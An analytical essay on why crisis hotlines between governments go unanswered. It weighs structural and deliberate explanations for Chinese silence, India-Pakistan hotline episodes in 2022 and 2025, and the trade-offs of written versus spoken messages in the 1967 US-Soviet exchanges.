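The Politburo Standing Committee, which has had seven members since 2012, is the Chinese Communist Party's highest decision-making body. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping heads both. Below these two bodies are "leading groups", committees of senior officials from the party, the government and sometimes the military who coordinate policy on a subject. The party turned its leading group on foreign affairs into a permanent commission in 2018. The foreign ministry carries out foreign policy and speaks for the government, but it does not command the military or outrank these party bodies.

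Much of the work between these bodies happens on paper. A ministry sends up a report or a request for instructions, senior leaders write comments on it, and the comments go back down as guidance. On public or diplomatic matters, this often produces agreed wording that every spokesperson then uses. An official who answers a foreign caller before the wording is settled risks contradicting it.

The fullest public account of China's decision-making process in a military crisis is by Drew Holliday, an adviser in the American defence attaché's office in Beijing. The account, published in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (edited by Kamphausen, 2023), draws on past crises, Chinese and American writings, and conversations with knowledgeable Chinese contacts. The table lists the steps for an unplanned incident, such as a collision, and the kind of evidence for each.

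| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese report | The unit reports through its regional command to the Joint Staff Department, whose chief informs the Central Military Commission | Inferred from the chain of command |
| American message | The US embassy contacts the Office for International Military Cooperation, which informs the commission through the defence minister | Foreigners know the office's role from experience; the rest is inferred |
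| Silence | The military stops exchanging messages with the other side | Observed in past crises |
| Deliberation | Leaders agree on the cause, a set of principles, the political aims and a strategy | Chinese writings and interviews, without minutes |
| Wider consultation | The foreign ministry and other civilian bodies advise on the political consequences | Formal roles are public; participants in a given crisis mostly are not |
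| Approval | Party leaders approve what officials may say, and contact resumes | American officials' accounts, without a published order |

In a crisis, authority in China moves to Beijing almost immediately. A retired senior Chinese officer told Holliday that a channel opens with "only two nodes: national leadership and the commander on the scene". In the United States, regional commanders and diplomats keep more of their authority in the first hours. American officials therefore most want information when their usual Chinese contacts are least able to give it. Holliday estimates that China's silence has historically lasted 12 to 24 hours, which fits the timings from 2001 and 2009 but not the wait after Belgrade.

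The leaders use this time to interpret the crisis as well as establish the facts. Holliday writes that they look for a political "root cause". After a collision, for example, an American investigator might blame a pilot's mistake, while Chinese leaders might blame the presence of American aircraft near China. They then choose principles to guide the response, such as showing resolve while avoiding war. Holliday compiled a checklist of questions that could shape the decision, including whether anyone Chinese has died, whether a politically sensitive date is near and what the public already knows. The drafters of a reply need at least provisional answers to many of these questions before they can say who is responsible.

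China's foreign ministry normally leads on international matters and may accept an American message while the military is silent. But Holliday found no institutional route for that message to reach the Central Military Commission in the first hours. The two organisations have working-level contacts for routine coordination, which are too slow and too junior for this purpose. The generals could therefore decide how to respond to an accident without the full explanation that an American ambassador had given a Chinese diplomat.

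It is unclear which Chinese office first receives a hotline message. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar, told Mishra (2024, *China*) that a telecommunications office in the party's central administration usually receives messages on the leaders' line. He cited reports that the same office receives defence messages and decides which military organisation should get them, but cautioned that the details are not well documented. International Crisis Group says American requests must pass through the Office for International Military Cooperation. Both accounts could be right if the telecommunications office handles the transmission and the military cooperation office arranges the call.

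China's formal institutions and the written procedure for requesting a call are public. In past crises, Chinese officials have often fallen silent and later returned with a settled position. Analysts infer most of what happens in between, and Holliday thinks some of it is probably habit rather than written rule. No published document shows the Standing Committee, a leading group and the Central Military Commission approving the same hotline reply in turn, so treating them as successive stages of approval would be a guess. In an urgent case, Xi might decide with a few generals and inform everyone else afterwards.

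### Why officials wait

Freeman and McFarland attribute the delay to differences in authority and in how information flows. On the American side, more people lower in the chain of command can make decisions in real time. The Chinese system, in their account, is built to send information and orders downwards, which limits what anyone below the top can decide. Junior Chinese officials also risk being accused of foreign influence if they deal directly with a foreign government. So no one wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and decided on a response, which Freeman and McFarland think "may take days if not longer".

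Other specialists describe the same restriction. Morris, a former China director at the Pentagon, and Marcrum write that Chinese officers can communicate in a crisis only after party leaders have approved their talking points. International Crisis Group adds that even senior Chinese officials can't decide for themselves whether to take an American call. These accounts are not fully independent, since they rely on many of the same episodes and on American officials involved in the calls.

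In terms of the approval model, many people in the Chinese military can receive a message, but almost nobody can answer it alone. Adding telephones or duty officers would not change that. Delays in reaching decision-makers would also matter a good deal, and the Belgrade bombing, the EP-3 collision and the shooting down of the balloon all happened on a weekend in Beijing. But Wei's refusal in 2023 was itself a decision, so a shortage of authority can't fully explain it. Whether Chinese leaders couldn't answer sooner or didn't want to is a separate question.

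The space line is an exception to the structural explanation. Zhao told Mishra that the American military can use it to send satellite collision warnings directly to its Chinese counterparts, without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies. These warnings are technical, and both sides lose if a satellite breaks up. Chinese leaders have evidently been willing to let specialists receive them. Zhao also mentions proposals to connect China's regional commands directly with foreign ones, which might avoid the central party bureaucracy. A direct line would save time only if the regional commander also had authority to speak.

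Disagreement over who should take a call has also caused delays. After Austin took office in January 2021, the Pentagon asked for a call with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, although Chinese officials had already proposed Wei, the defence minister and Austin's counterpart in protocol. The Americans had good reason to prefer Xu, who outranked Wei and, unlike him, was in the chain of command, but Chinese officials took the request as a slight. Austin reached neither man until he spoke to Wei on 20 April 2022, some 15 months after his appointment.

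### Xi's control of the military and the removal of senior officers

Xi has concentrated authority over the military since he became party leader in 2012. Kamphausen and Jeremy Rausch write that the reforms of 2015 and 2016 strengthened the "chairman responsibility system", which puts the Central Military Commission under Xi's sole leadership. An anti-corruption campaign removed rival and potentially disloyal officers. Kamphausen and Rausch conclude that Xi has more influence over military affairs than other recent Chinese leaders had.

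In Hermann and Hermann's terms, the decision unit has moved from a single group towards a predominant leader. Fewer people can now object to a text, but more decisions wait for Xi, and the available timings don't show which effect is larger. Chinese officials were silent for 12 hours in 2001 and a day in 2009, so the problem predates him. Both the successful calls of 2020 and 2021 and the refusals of 2022 and 2023 came under Xi. Holliday warns against assuming that Chinese leaders will respond as they did two decades ago, and that warning also applies to the 12-to-24-hour estimate.

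The removals have since reached the top of the Central Military Commission. Six officers joined Xi on it in October 2022. One of them, Li Shangfu, lost his post as defence minister a year later, and his successor, Dong Jun, took office without a seat on the commission. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman, and Miao Hua, the head of political work, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, also a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left only Zhang Shengmin of the six.

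These changes affected both routes in Holliday's account. The Chinese unit's report was supposed to reach the commission through the chief of the Joint Staff Department, and the American message through the defence minister. Both officials sat on the commission when Holliday was writing. A minister without a seat has to pass a message to someone who has one, which adds a step, and an acting chief of staff may be less willing to give Xi unwelcome news. Xi's personal staff may have found other ways to get information to him, so the effect could be small.

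The removals may not have much reduced the number of people who could answer Washington on their own authority, if the generals already needed approval for every substantive reply. But China did lose people who could brief Xi, draft an answer or recognise an American counterpart's voice on the telephone. Their replacements have seen what happened to them and may be more reluctant to act without instructions. The timed episodes end in February 2023, before any of these six officers lost his post, so they can't show whether replies have slowed since.

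## Is the delay caused by structure or by unwillingness?

Structure and unwillingness both seem to cause delay, but at different points in a crisis. The need for approval from the top better explains the first 12 to 24 hours of Chinese silence. It can't explain outright refusals, or calls that still go unanswered after the government has published its own version of events. China isn't the only state that delays deliberately. In May 2025, India took about six hours to respond to a Pakistani request to talk and carried out more strikes in the meantime.

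### Reasons for staying silent

Some Chinese scholars describe silence as a signal of displeasure. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication" to show resolve and apply pressure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes her and concludes that unanswered calls are a choice rather than a sign of incompetence. The best evidence for this conclusion is from 1999, when Jiang Zemin spoke to Boris Yeltsin four days before speaking to Bill Clinton.

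A second explanation is that hotlines make American risk-taking safer. Tong Zhao, the nuclear policy scholar, says Chinese leaders fear that a working hotline would embolden American surveillance near China. Freeman and McFarland write that China sees hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Michael Green, who advised the Bush White House on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that Beijing wants Americans to be "anxious and nervous". Chinese conduct in official talks supports this explanation. According to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, Chinese negotiators have resisted improving crisis procedures unless the talks also cover the American policies they blame for crises.

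Delay may also bring a bargaining advantage. Hu Bo of Peking University writes that major powers in a crisis want to prevent incidents, but also to limit their adversary without much sacrifice and keep their own forces free to act. In 2001 China was holding the American aircraft and its crew, so delay hurt the United States more than it hurt China.

Hu also argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in power, while China is weaker than the United States and can't risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. The main evidence is that Moscow answered its hotline and Beijing often doesn't, but the two governments differ in many other ways.

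Finally, officials may not know what happened. Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody in the Chinese military wants to take bad news to the top. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders probably received limited and distorted information in 2001 because the agencies did not share what they knew. Such ignorance is partly a result of structure. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), which covers several countries, the political scientist Tyler Jost similarly finds that leaders miscalculate less when their agencies can both reach them and share information with each other. Jost studied the quality of decisions rather than their speed, but a leader who receives conflicting reports will probably also need longer to answer.

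Michael Swaine's Quincy Institute manual, current to August 2026, makes the fullest case that structure causes the delay. Swaine warns American officials not to treat early silence as hostile. Like Holliday, he believes that Chinese leaders settle their position before they respond. He draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. The simulations let him watch Chinese participants deliberate, which nobody outside the government can do in a real crisis. But the participants were not in office, and people who explain their own system to foreigners may prefer to attribute a delay to slow decision-making rather than to a deliberate attempt to worry the other side.

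Each explanation predicts silence in different circumstances.

| Explanation | Silence is likely | Silence is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | When a reply needs a new position, whatever the stakes | When leaders have already settled what to say |
| Displeasure | After acts the government condemns | With governments it is on good terms with |
| Safer risk-taking | After incidents involving patrols or surveillance near its territory | After accidents elsewhere |
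| Bargaining advantage | While waiting improves its position | Once waiting becomes costly |
| Unequal power | Towards stronger states | Towards equals and weaker states |
| Ignorance | Until someone establishes the facts | When its own forces caused the event |

### China's calls and the fear of attack

Chinese leaders took the Pentagon's call in autumn 2020, when they feared an attack, but refused one in 2023, when they were angry about the balloon. This suggests that willingness affects response speed, because structure alone would make China slow whatever the stakes.

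On 28 and 29 October 2020, the two days before General Milley's call, American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group by video, according to a Pentagon release reprinted by Defense-Aerospace (2020). The Chinese side included officers from the Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea, where Beijing expected the attack. Collin Koh, a Singapore-based analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China-US tension*, connected the meeting with Chinese fears of an American provocation.

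The working group and Milley's call seem to fit the Jamestown Foundation's conclusion that Beijing answers when it takes the risk of escalation seriously. But officials had presumably scheduled the working group some time before, and the structural explanation also allows for Milley's call, since China could listen to a reassurance without forming a new position. A much better test would be a case in which China feared escalation and had to answer a difficult question.

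The Soviet record is more helpful because the response times survive. In June 1967, Soviet leaders took nearly eight hours over one reply and about half an hour over another, when war threatened. Their decision-making structure hadn't changed in the four days between the replies, so it can't explain the difference in speed.

China's lines with its neighbours vary too. Chinese and Indian officers on their disputed border can call each other immediately on at least six lines between brigades or battalions. According to the Jamestown Foundation, these are the only Chinese hotlines that work without a 48-hour procedure. But China did not answer when the Philippines called on their maritime line during a dispute in August 2023. The Philippines is much weaker than China, so Hu's argument about unequal power can't explain why China didn't answer.

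The border phone lines also make it harder to separate structure from unwillingness. A Chinese colonel facing Indian troops can talk because Beijing authorized him to, but it has not given the same authority to the staff who answer American calls. During a crisis, that lack of authority constrains whoever picks up the phone, but leaving it in place for 20 years, despite American complaints after each failure, amounts to a policy.

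### The radar incident of December 2025

Public statements can also help show whether structure or unwillingness caused a delay. In 2001 China issued its first statement at about the same time as it first met with the Americans, so its officials had probably been waiting for an official position. If a state has issued a statement but still doesn't answer the phone, the need for clearance no longer explains the delay well.

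The order was apparently different in a dispute between China and Japan. Their defence ministries opened a direct line in spring 2023. On 6 December 2025, Chinese fighters from the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* twice directed their radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa. Pilots treat this as dangerous because an aircraft may use the same radar to aim a missile. Relations were already poor because the Japanese prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, had said a month earlier that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

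Unnamed officials told the Japanese press that Tokyo tried the defence line and got no answer. China's navy published its version on 7 December, accusing the Japanese aircraft of disrupting announced flight training. If the press reports are right, the Chinese government could agree on a position within a day but still chose not to discuss it by telephone. The reports don't establish when Tokyo called, though. If it tried only in the first hours, officials in Beijing may still have been waiting for instructions.

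Communication worked at a lower level, between the ships' crews. China released a recording in which the crew of a Chinese warship radioed a Japanese warship that the carrier was about to begin flight training, and the Japanese crew confirmed that they had heard. They needed no approval from Tokyo to acknowledge the message. Japan's defence minister, Koizumi Shinjiro, objected that the Chinese crew had not said where or exactly when the aircraft would fly.

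Displeasure fits this case well. So does the fear of making surveillance safer, because the Japanese fighters had taken off to monitor the carrier's aircraft. Unequal power fits poorly, since China's armed forces are much larger than Japan's.

### The accidental missile of March 2022

India and Pakistan are a useful comparison because their heads of military operations have a direct line that both armies use routinely. Each end belongs to one senior officer, so a call doesn't have to go through a large committee to reach the person meant to answer it. Even so, the time India has taken to answer or explain itself has varied widely.

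On the evening of 9 March 2022, India fired a missile into Pakistan. The Indian defence ministry later attributed the launch to a technical fault during routine maintenance, in a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Nobody died. India did not use the hotline, according to unnamed Indian officials cited by BNN Bloomberg (2022). Air force officers instead shut down the missile systems to prevent another launch. Pakistan's military described the incident publicly on 10 March, and India admitted the launch only on 11 March.

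Moeed Yusuf, Pakistan's national security adviser, complained that India had taken "two and a half days", according to The EurAsian Times, though the dates suggest about two. Some Indian sources said that India had told Pakistan much earlier. *The missile incident and Indian misinformation*, from the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, replied that these sources gave no time or office for the message and that no official Indian statement mentioned one. The Pakistani version seems more convincing, because a government accused of silence would have good reason to publish proof that it had told Pakistan.

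Most of the motives attributed to China don't apply to India here. India had no grievance to signal and nothing to bargain for, and it had the stronger armed forces. Not knowing the cause might have justified a brief delay, but the launch crew knew at once that a missile had launched, and India could have said it was an accident before finishing an investigation.

Structure may explain part of the delay. The air force fired the missile, but the hotline belonged to the army. The two countries' agreement on announcing missile tests covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles, so no notification form existed for the accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile. Somebody also had to decide whether to admit the error, which meant consequences for those responsible. The government dismissed three air force officers that August (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have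 Led to Warlike Situation*). Fear of blame might have slowed reporting within India, much as Cha believes it does in China.

The Indian government later told a court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation. If officials thought so at the time, they were still slow to respond. Pakistan's restraint helped. Its military spokesman said the missile was unarmed and left India to explain it, according to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India Pakistan missile agreement*. A Pakistani commander who was less sure that the missile was unarmed would have had to choose a response without an explanation from India.

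### The call that ended the fighting in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed a group based in Pakistan and attacked nine sites there on 7 May. The two countries exchanged drone, missile and air strikes until 10 May. The table lists the reported contacts between their directors of military operations, Rajiv Ghai of India and Kashif Abdullah of Pakistan, with times given in Indian time.

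| Time | Contact | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May, 1:30 a.m. | India calls to explain its strikes | Pakistan rejects the approach | Apparently none |
| 10 May, about 9:00 to 9:30 a.m. | Pakistan asks to talk | India takes the call at 3:35 p.m. | 6 to 6½ hours |
| 10 May, 3:35 p.m. | Pakistan proposes a halt | India agrees, with firing to stop at 5 p.m. | Same call, by Ghai's account |
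| 12 May, noon | Time set for a follow-up call | The call begins at about 5 p.m. | 5 hours |

*How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* (Jacob, 2025) reports that India made the first call as its strikes ended, 25 minutes after they began. India had spent two weeks preparing its response to the Pahalgam attack and could have settled the message in advance. In 2022, it had to explain an event it hadn't planned, and took two days. This supports the structural explanation, because the same government responded much faster when it had time to prepare its message.

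Pakistan's answer was also quick. According to Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*, Ghai said his counterpart "brusquely turned down" the approach and warned that a severe response was inevitable. The reply was substantive but did nothing to stop the fighting.

The delay on 10 May is the clearest case of unwillingness in either country's record. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior military officer, said in August 2026 that Pakistan had called that morning and India had kept it waiting. "We had not even executed half of our plans," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*. DNA's *What happened when Pakistan called India, pleading to stop attacks* (2026) adds that India launched another wave of strikes in the meantime. The equipment worked and Ghai knew about the request, since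 he remembered receiving it as his staff gathered to discuss the previous night (The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025)).

Chauhan was speaking 15 months later and had reason to present the wait as strength. Ghai's words the day after the call are less boastful but also suggest that the wait was deliberate. He said many objectives had been met and "it was decided that the contact will be accepted" (Open Magazine's *IAF pounding of air bases, command and military infra* (2025)). He didn't say who had decided, so some of the six hours may have been spent consulting political leaders. Nobody has published a record that would show how much time went on that and how much on waiting for the next strikes to land.

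Pakistan's military spokesman gave a different account on 11 May, saying that Pakistan had never asked for a ceasefire. He said India had requested one on the night of its first strikes, and Pakistan had said it would talk only after retaliating. By this account, the contact on the morning of 10 May was Pakistan's answer to a request made about 80 hours earlier. The two accounts differ on who wanted to stop, but in both, a government deliberately delayed until it had done more damage.

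Pakistan's behaviour changed quickly too. On the night of 9 May another of its spokesmen rejected calls for de-escalation, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). About 12 hours later, by India's account, Pakistan asked to talk. Pakistan had not reorganised its decision-making overnight, but by then India had struck several air bases, Pakistan had carried out its own attack, and American officials were pressing both governments. *Four Days in May* gives the United States a major role in the final hours, although the Indian government told parliament that the two directors had reached the understanding "directly" (The Northlines' *Pak DGMO seeks ceasefire, Govt informs RS*). If Washington helped arrange the call, part of the delay on the hotline was time spent negotiating elsewhere.

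The follow-up call on 12 May started five hours late, reportedly because Pakistan wanted to discuss subjects beyond the directors' "military mandate" (The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025)). This explanation, which comes from the Indian side, shows how narrow authority can delay a call even between two willing officers, if one wants to raise subjects that the other is not authorised to discuss.

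### A slow memorandum in Washington

American agencies can also hold up an agreed text. On 26 September 2026, shortly after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication and prevention. Seven weeks later they were still negotiating. Kommersant's *SCMP* reports that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover, while Beijing was keen to conclude it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* also attributes the slow progress to disagreement within the US administration. Both articles rely on the same South China Morning Post report, which cited unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

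In Tsebelis's terms, the three American institutions were behaving like veto players with different preferences. The negotiation weakens the idea that slow clearance is peculiar to China. However, because it took place over several weeks, it is weak evidence of how fast Washington would answer an urgent call, since officials have more time to argue when there is no emergency.

Beijing's enthusiasm for the memorandum is harder to interpret because it seems to contradict the view that Chinese leaders dislike hotlines. Freeman and McFarland had already argued in January 2026 that Beijing values negotiating such agreements because doing so improves relations, but tends to ignore the resulting channels in a crisis. A signed memorandum would be consistent with either view until someone tried to use the channel.

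US and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The working group had already met in October 2020, and China's defence ministry counted the November session as the fourth (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* wrongly calls it the first, probably because it was the first since the September announcement, as the article explains further down. The Chinese count implies two meetings in between if it starts with the 2020 session, but it may not, because the group's name has changed slightly since then. In May 2024 the Pentagon had announced plans to hold a meeting by the end of that year.

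Other military contacts have become more frequent. At policy talks in December 2025, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, repeated that the United States supports a wider range of communication between the two militaries (Department of War, *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*, 2025). In July 2026 he described the relationship as a "once broken" channel under repair (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, the head of China's Eastern Theater Command, in Canada in late summer. Naval and air officers discussed maritime safety in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. In Shanghai they also reviewed how well the two sides were following their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*,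 2026).

Officials scheduled these meetings in advance, and none took place during a crisis. The meetings may make a later call easier, because officers will know whom they are calling. But Beijing's rules on authority determine whether the Chinese officer who answers could say anything, and the published accounts of the talks mention no change to those rules.

### Few cases and secret logs

The evidence that Chinese leaders are more likely to answer when they are afraid rests on very few calls. Of the six American attempts between 1999 and 2023 described earlier, three eventually got an answer. Adding Milley's calls of October 2020 and January 2021, when Chinese leaders seem to have been worried, gives eight attempts and five answers. If fear made no difference, the chance that both of Milley's calls would be among the five answered is 5/8 × 4/7, or 36 percent. With the same six attempts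 for comparison, that chance would fall below 5 percent only if there were at least nine calls made when Chinese leaders were afraid, all of them answered.

Even the number of attempts is uncertain. Green told The Christian Science Monitor that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang after the 2001 collision. In other accounts, neither president used the leaders' line. Both accounts could be true if Bush's staff tried ordinary diplomatic channels, but a researcher would have to decide whether to record no call, one failed call or 12. Governments keep the logs secret, and officials tend to disclose the episodes that make them look patient or strong.

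Some failures to communicate are never recorded. If American officials expect no answer, they may not call, and a count of unanswered calls will then miss occasions when a call would have helped. India's decision not to use the hotline in March 2022 became public only because its missile had landed in Pakistan.

The effect of structure is also hard to isolate because structure varies along with other things. China differs from the United States in who may speak, but also in its political system, its military strength and its view of American patrols, so comparing the two countries' response times can't show which difference matters. Jost also argues that leaders choose their institutions partly according to how much they fear their own officials. A leader who distrusts his generals may stop them from talking to foreigners and also be wary of foreign contact himself. Slow replies would then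 accompany centralised authority even if centralisation caused none of the delay.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of this. India's army and political system were much the same in 2022 and 2025, as was the Soviet leadership on 6 and 10 June 1967, yet response speed changed a great deal in both countries. The message and the danger also changed, so these comparisons are better for ruling out a fixed structural delay than for measuring how much time structure adds.

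Research on whether hotlines work has similar weaknesses. Christian Ruhl, who reviewed hotlines for Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, found little empirical evidence and no good way to tell how past crises would have gone without one. He also noted that improving relations could lead two governments both to set up a hotline and to settle their disputes peacefully, without the hotline causing the settlement. Similarly, two governments that answer each other within minutes may do so because they already want the crisis to end.

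## Is a faster answer a better one, and what do written texts add?

A faster answer is better only if it is accurate and the government will keep to it. At Khasham in 2018, Russian officers promptly assured the Americans that the attackers were not their people, although many of them worked for a Russian military company. Writing an answer down gives officials time to check it and lets the other side read it more than once. It also takes longer, but a government could partly make up for the delay by confirming at once that a message had arrived and sending its considered reply later.

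### Why the first hotline carried text

The 1963 agreement, as reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), did not include a telephone. According to the Arms Control Association, the two leaders would have relied too much on rapid translation on a telephone, while a telegraph gave them time to read carefully before they responded. The telegraph also kept them from making spontaneous remarks that the other side might misunderstand.

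Speech through an interpreter would have conveyed words about as fast as the original teletype, which printed 66 words a minute. People talk at roughly 130 to 150 words a minute, but the rate falls by half, to between 65 and 75, if an interpreter repeats each passage in the other language. The telephone's main advantage is that a listener can interrupt to ask what the speaker means. Asking the same question by teletype required a new message, which had to be translated and approved.

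Each government wrote in its own language, so the other capital received its exact words. This mattered on 10 June 1967, when Premier Kosygin threatened Soviet action against Israel. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, told Davis that he had personally checked that the Russian text contained the words "including military". After a telephone call, he would have had only an interpreter's version and other people's memories, unless someone had recorded it.

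Johnson's advisers had Kosygin's exact words, but they still discussed whether he really meant to send forces or was testing them. Some worried that too polite a reply would look like backing down. Hearing Kosygin's voice might have given them a clue, or it might have misled them. Johnson could have answered with threats of his own, but he sent a calm message. Because he was answering in writing, he had time to consider the tone.

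Text can also carry details that are awkward to dictate. In April 1983, President Ronald Reagan endorsed a proposal to add a fax link to the hotline for sending full pages of text, maps and graphs, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983). A map would have been useful in 1967, when the two governments argued over how far Israeli troops had advanced into Syria.

### "Comrade Kosygin"

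Written messages can still be misunderstood. Johnson's first message of the 1967 war was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin", a form of address that Soviet communists used among themselves, and the Russians wondered whether the American president was making fun of them.

Thompson learned of this from Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who had been at the Moscow end of the line and was startled by the greeting. The American operators had apparently asked their Soviet colleagues how to address the premier and copied the answer. Dobrynin guessed as much, and the mistake did no known harm. But he knew Americans well, and a reader without his experience might have taken the greeting as an insult on the first morning of a war.

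On the telephone, Kosygin might have heard from Johnson's tone that he wasn't joking. A longer White House review might also have caught the error, but only if the greeting was in the draft the advisers saw and the operators didn't add it afterwards. Thompson was recalling the episode more than a year later, and his account of how the Soviets reacted came from one man.

### Errors and compromises

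An official who answers alone can be quick but has nobody else to notice a mistake. Suppose the official has to judge whether a radar track is an attack or an exercise, and gets such questions wrong 20 percent of the time. If five officials with the same error rate vote, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 6 percent of the time.

But officials in one room usually rely on the same reports. Suppose half of each person's errors come from a false report that everybody has read. The majority is then wrong in 11 percent of cases, because voting corrects private mistakes but not the shared one. A second source of information might improve accuracy more than several extra advisers would.

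Laboratory evidence suggests that groups can be more accurate than individuals without needing more information. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students watch a computer draw coloured balls from an imaginary urn. The urn began with equal numbers of two colours, and at an unannounced point the mix changed to 70–30. Players had to judge when the mix had changed and in which direction, losing points for each draw they waited. They played both alone and in groups of five, which sometimes decided by majority and sometimes had to be unanimous.

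In Blinder and Morgan's first experiment, groups did better on average than individuals and waited no longer, and the decision rule made no significant difference to their delay. A second experiment, in which players set interest rates for a simulated economy, produced similar results. Blinder and Morgan counted delay in draws or simulated quarters, so a group could argue for several minutes without its delay increasing. The results are therefore compatible with the approval-time model, in which unanimity is slow. The players also wanted the same outcome and had no text to negotiate. The experiments suggest that groups need no more information than individuals before deciding, but they are weaker evidence that groups can answer a foreign government as quickly.

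The 1967 records show what the additional people contributed. On 10 June the advisers doubted whether Moscow had persuaded Syria to accept a ceasefire, so someone added a request for confirmation to the American reply. Thompson warned that the Soviets might suspect Washington of wanting to bring down the Syrian government, a danger that a less experienced official might have missed. The extra checking did not make that morning's replies slow.

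Committees make their own kind of mistake when they settle a disagreement by leaving out whatever caused it. The Soviet statement on Chernobyl left out the facts that neighbouring countries most needed. Secrecy may explain this better than compromise, but the effect on a foreign reader is the same. A vague answer also tends to prompt another question, and dealing with it uses up the time saved by avoiding an argument at home.

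### General Milley's promise

A faster answer can also carry less authority. When General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020, he offered reassurance and also made a promise. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes his reported words: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

The remark became public in September 2021 through *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Donald Trump, who was president during the calls, suggested that Milley had committed treason. Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary when Milley spoke to Li again in January 2021, said he had not authorised that call and described it as insubordination.

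Milley defended himself before a Senate committee later that month. He testified that Mark Esper, the defense secretary in October 2020, had directed the first call, and that Miller's office had helped coordinate the second. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second. Milley said he knew Trump did not intend to attack China and that his task was to convey this.

If that testimony is accurate, Milley was not acting secretly or alone, and he had good grounds for making at least the October call. Miller's objection is harder to dismiss for the January call, because coordinating with a secretary's staff is not the same as getting the secretary's approval. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and does not command American forces, so even with permission to call, Milley could report that he knew of no plan to attack but could not commit a president to warning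 China before one.

Li needed to know whether an attack was imminent, which Milley was well placed to know, and he may not have needed a binding promise. A written message might have avoided the dispute, since Esper's staff would probably have removed the sentence about calling ahead. That message would have been safer for Milley but possibly less convincing to Li, who on the phone was hearing from an officer he had dealt with before.

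### What hotline histories leave out

The communication scholars Taylor and Bean (2022) argue in *Close Calls* that people who write about hotlines pay too much attention to equipment. Drawing on memoirs, policy documents and earlier histories, they find that writers tend to treat a hotline as a set of cables and terminals that either works or fails, and communication as the transfer of information between its two ends. This view leaves out how the people at each end interpret a message, a choice of medium or a silence.

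Taylor and Bean's clearest example is the supposed contrast between writing and speech. Histories associate written messages with precision, formality and calm, and speech with emotion, impulsiveness and deception. But people can also lie in writing. Simon and Simon found that the Soviets used the 1967 texts to obscure their intentions and gain time, as well as to share information. Taylor and Bean accept that text has advantages but call the preference for its qualities partly arbitrary.

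The Soviet behaviour Davis recorded supports them. Before starting the exchange in 1967, Moscow asked more than once when Johnson would be at the American end. His presence would hardly have mattered if the hotline had only delivered text, because translators and advisers would handle the message first. The Soviets seem to have wanted something closer to a conversation between leaders, even though the hotline printed its messages.

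Governments also send signals outside their written messages. On 10 June Johnson answered a threat with restrained language while his fleet turned towards the eastern Mediterranean, so the hotline text contains only part of the American answer. Ignoring a call sends a signal too, though the caller may misjudge its meaning.

Taylor and Bean question whether written exchange will remain fast enough as new weapons leave less time for decisions. They suggest training officials to improvise and build trust quickly, and want designers to allow for both fast and slow exchanges. They cite Simon and Simon's observation that text can be too slow compared with audio and video, or too fast if a government answers before consulting its allies.

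Their article makes a conceptual argument. They didn't measure response times or misunderstandings, and they don't show that a voice line would have worked better in any particular crisis. Equipment also mattered a great deal in 1962, when Khrushchev's letter took 11 hours to reach Washington, so the criticism is more persuasive for modern lines.

### Acknowledge now, answer later

A government can treat acknowledging a message and replying to its substance as separate tasks with different deadlines. A duty officer confirms receipt within minutes, and the decision unit then takes as long as it needs to reply. Henry Kissinger did something similar in October 1973, when he called the Soviet ambassador about Brezhnev's letter hours before the written reply was ready, though his call included a warning that a duty officer could not have given.

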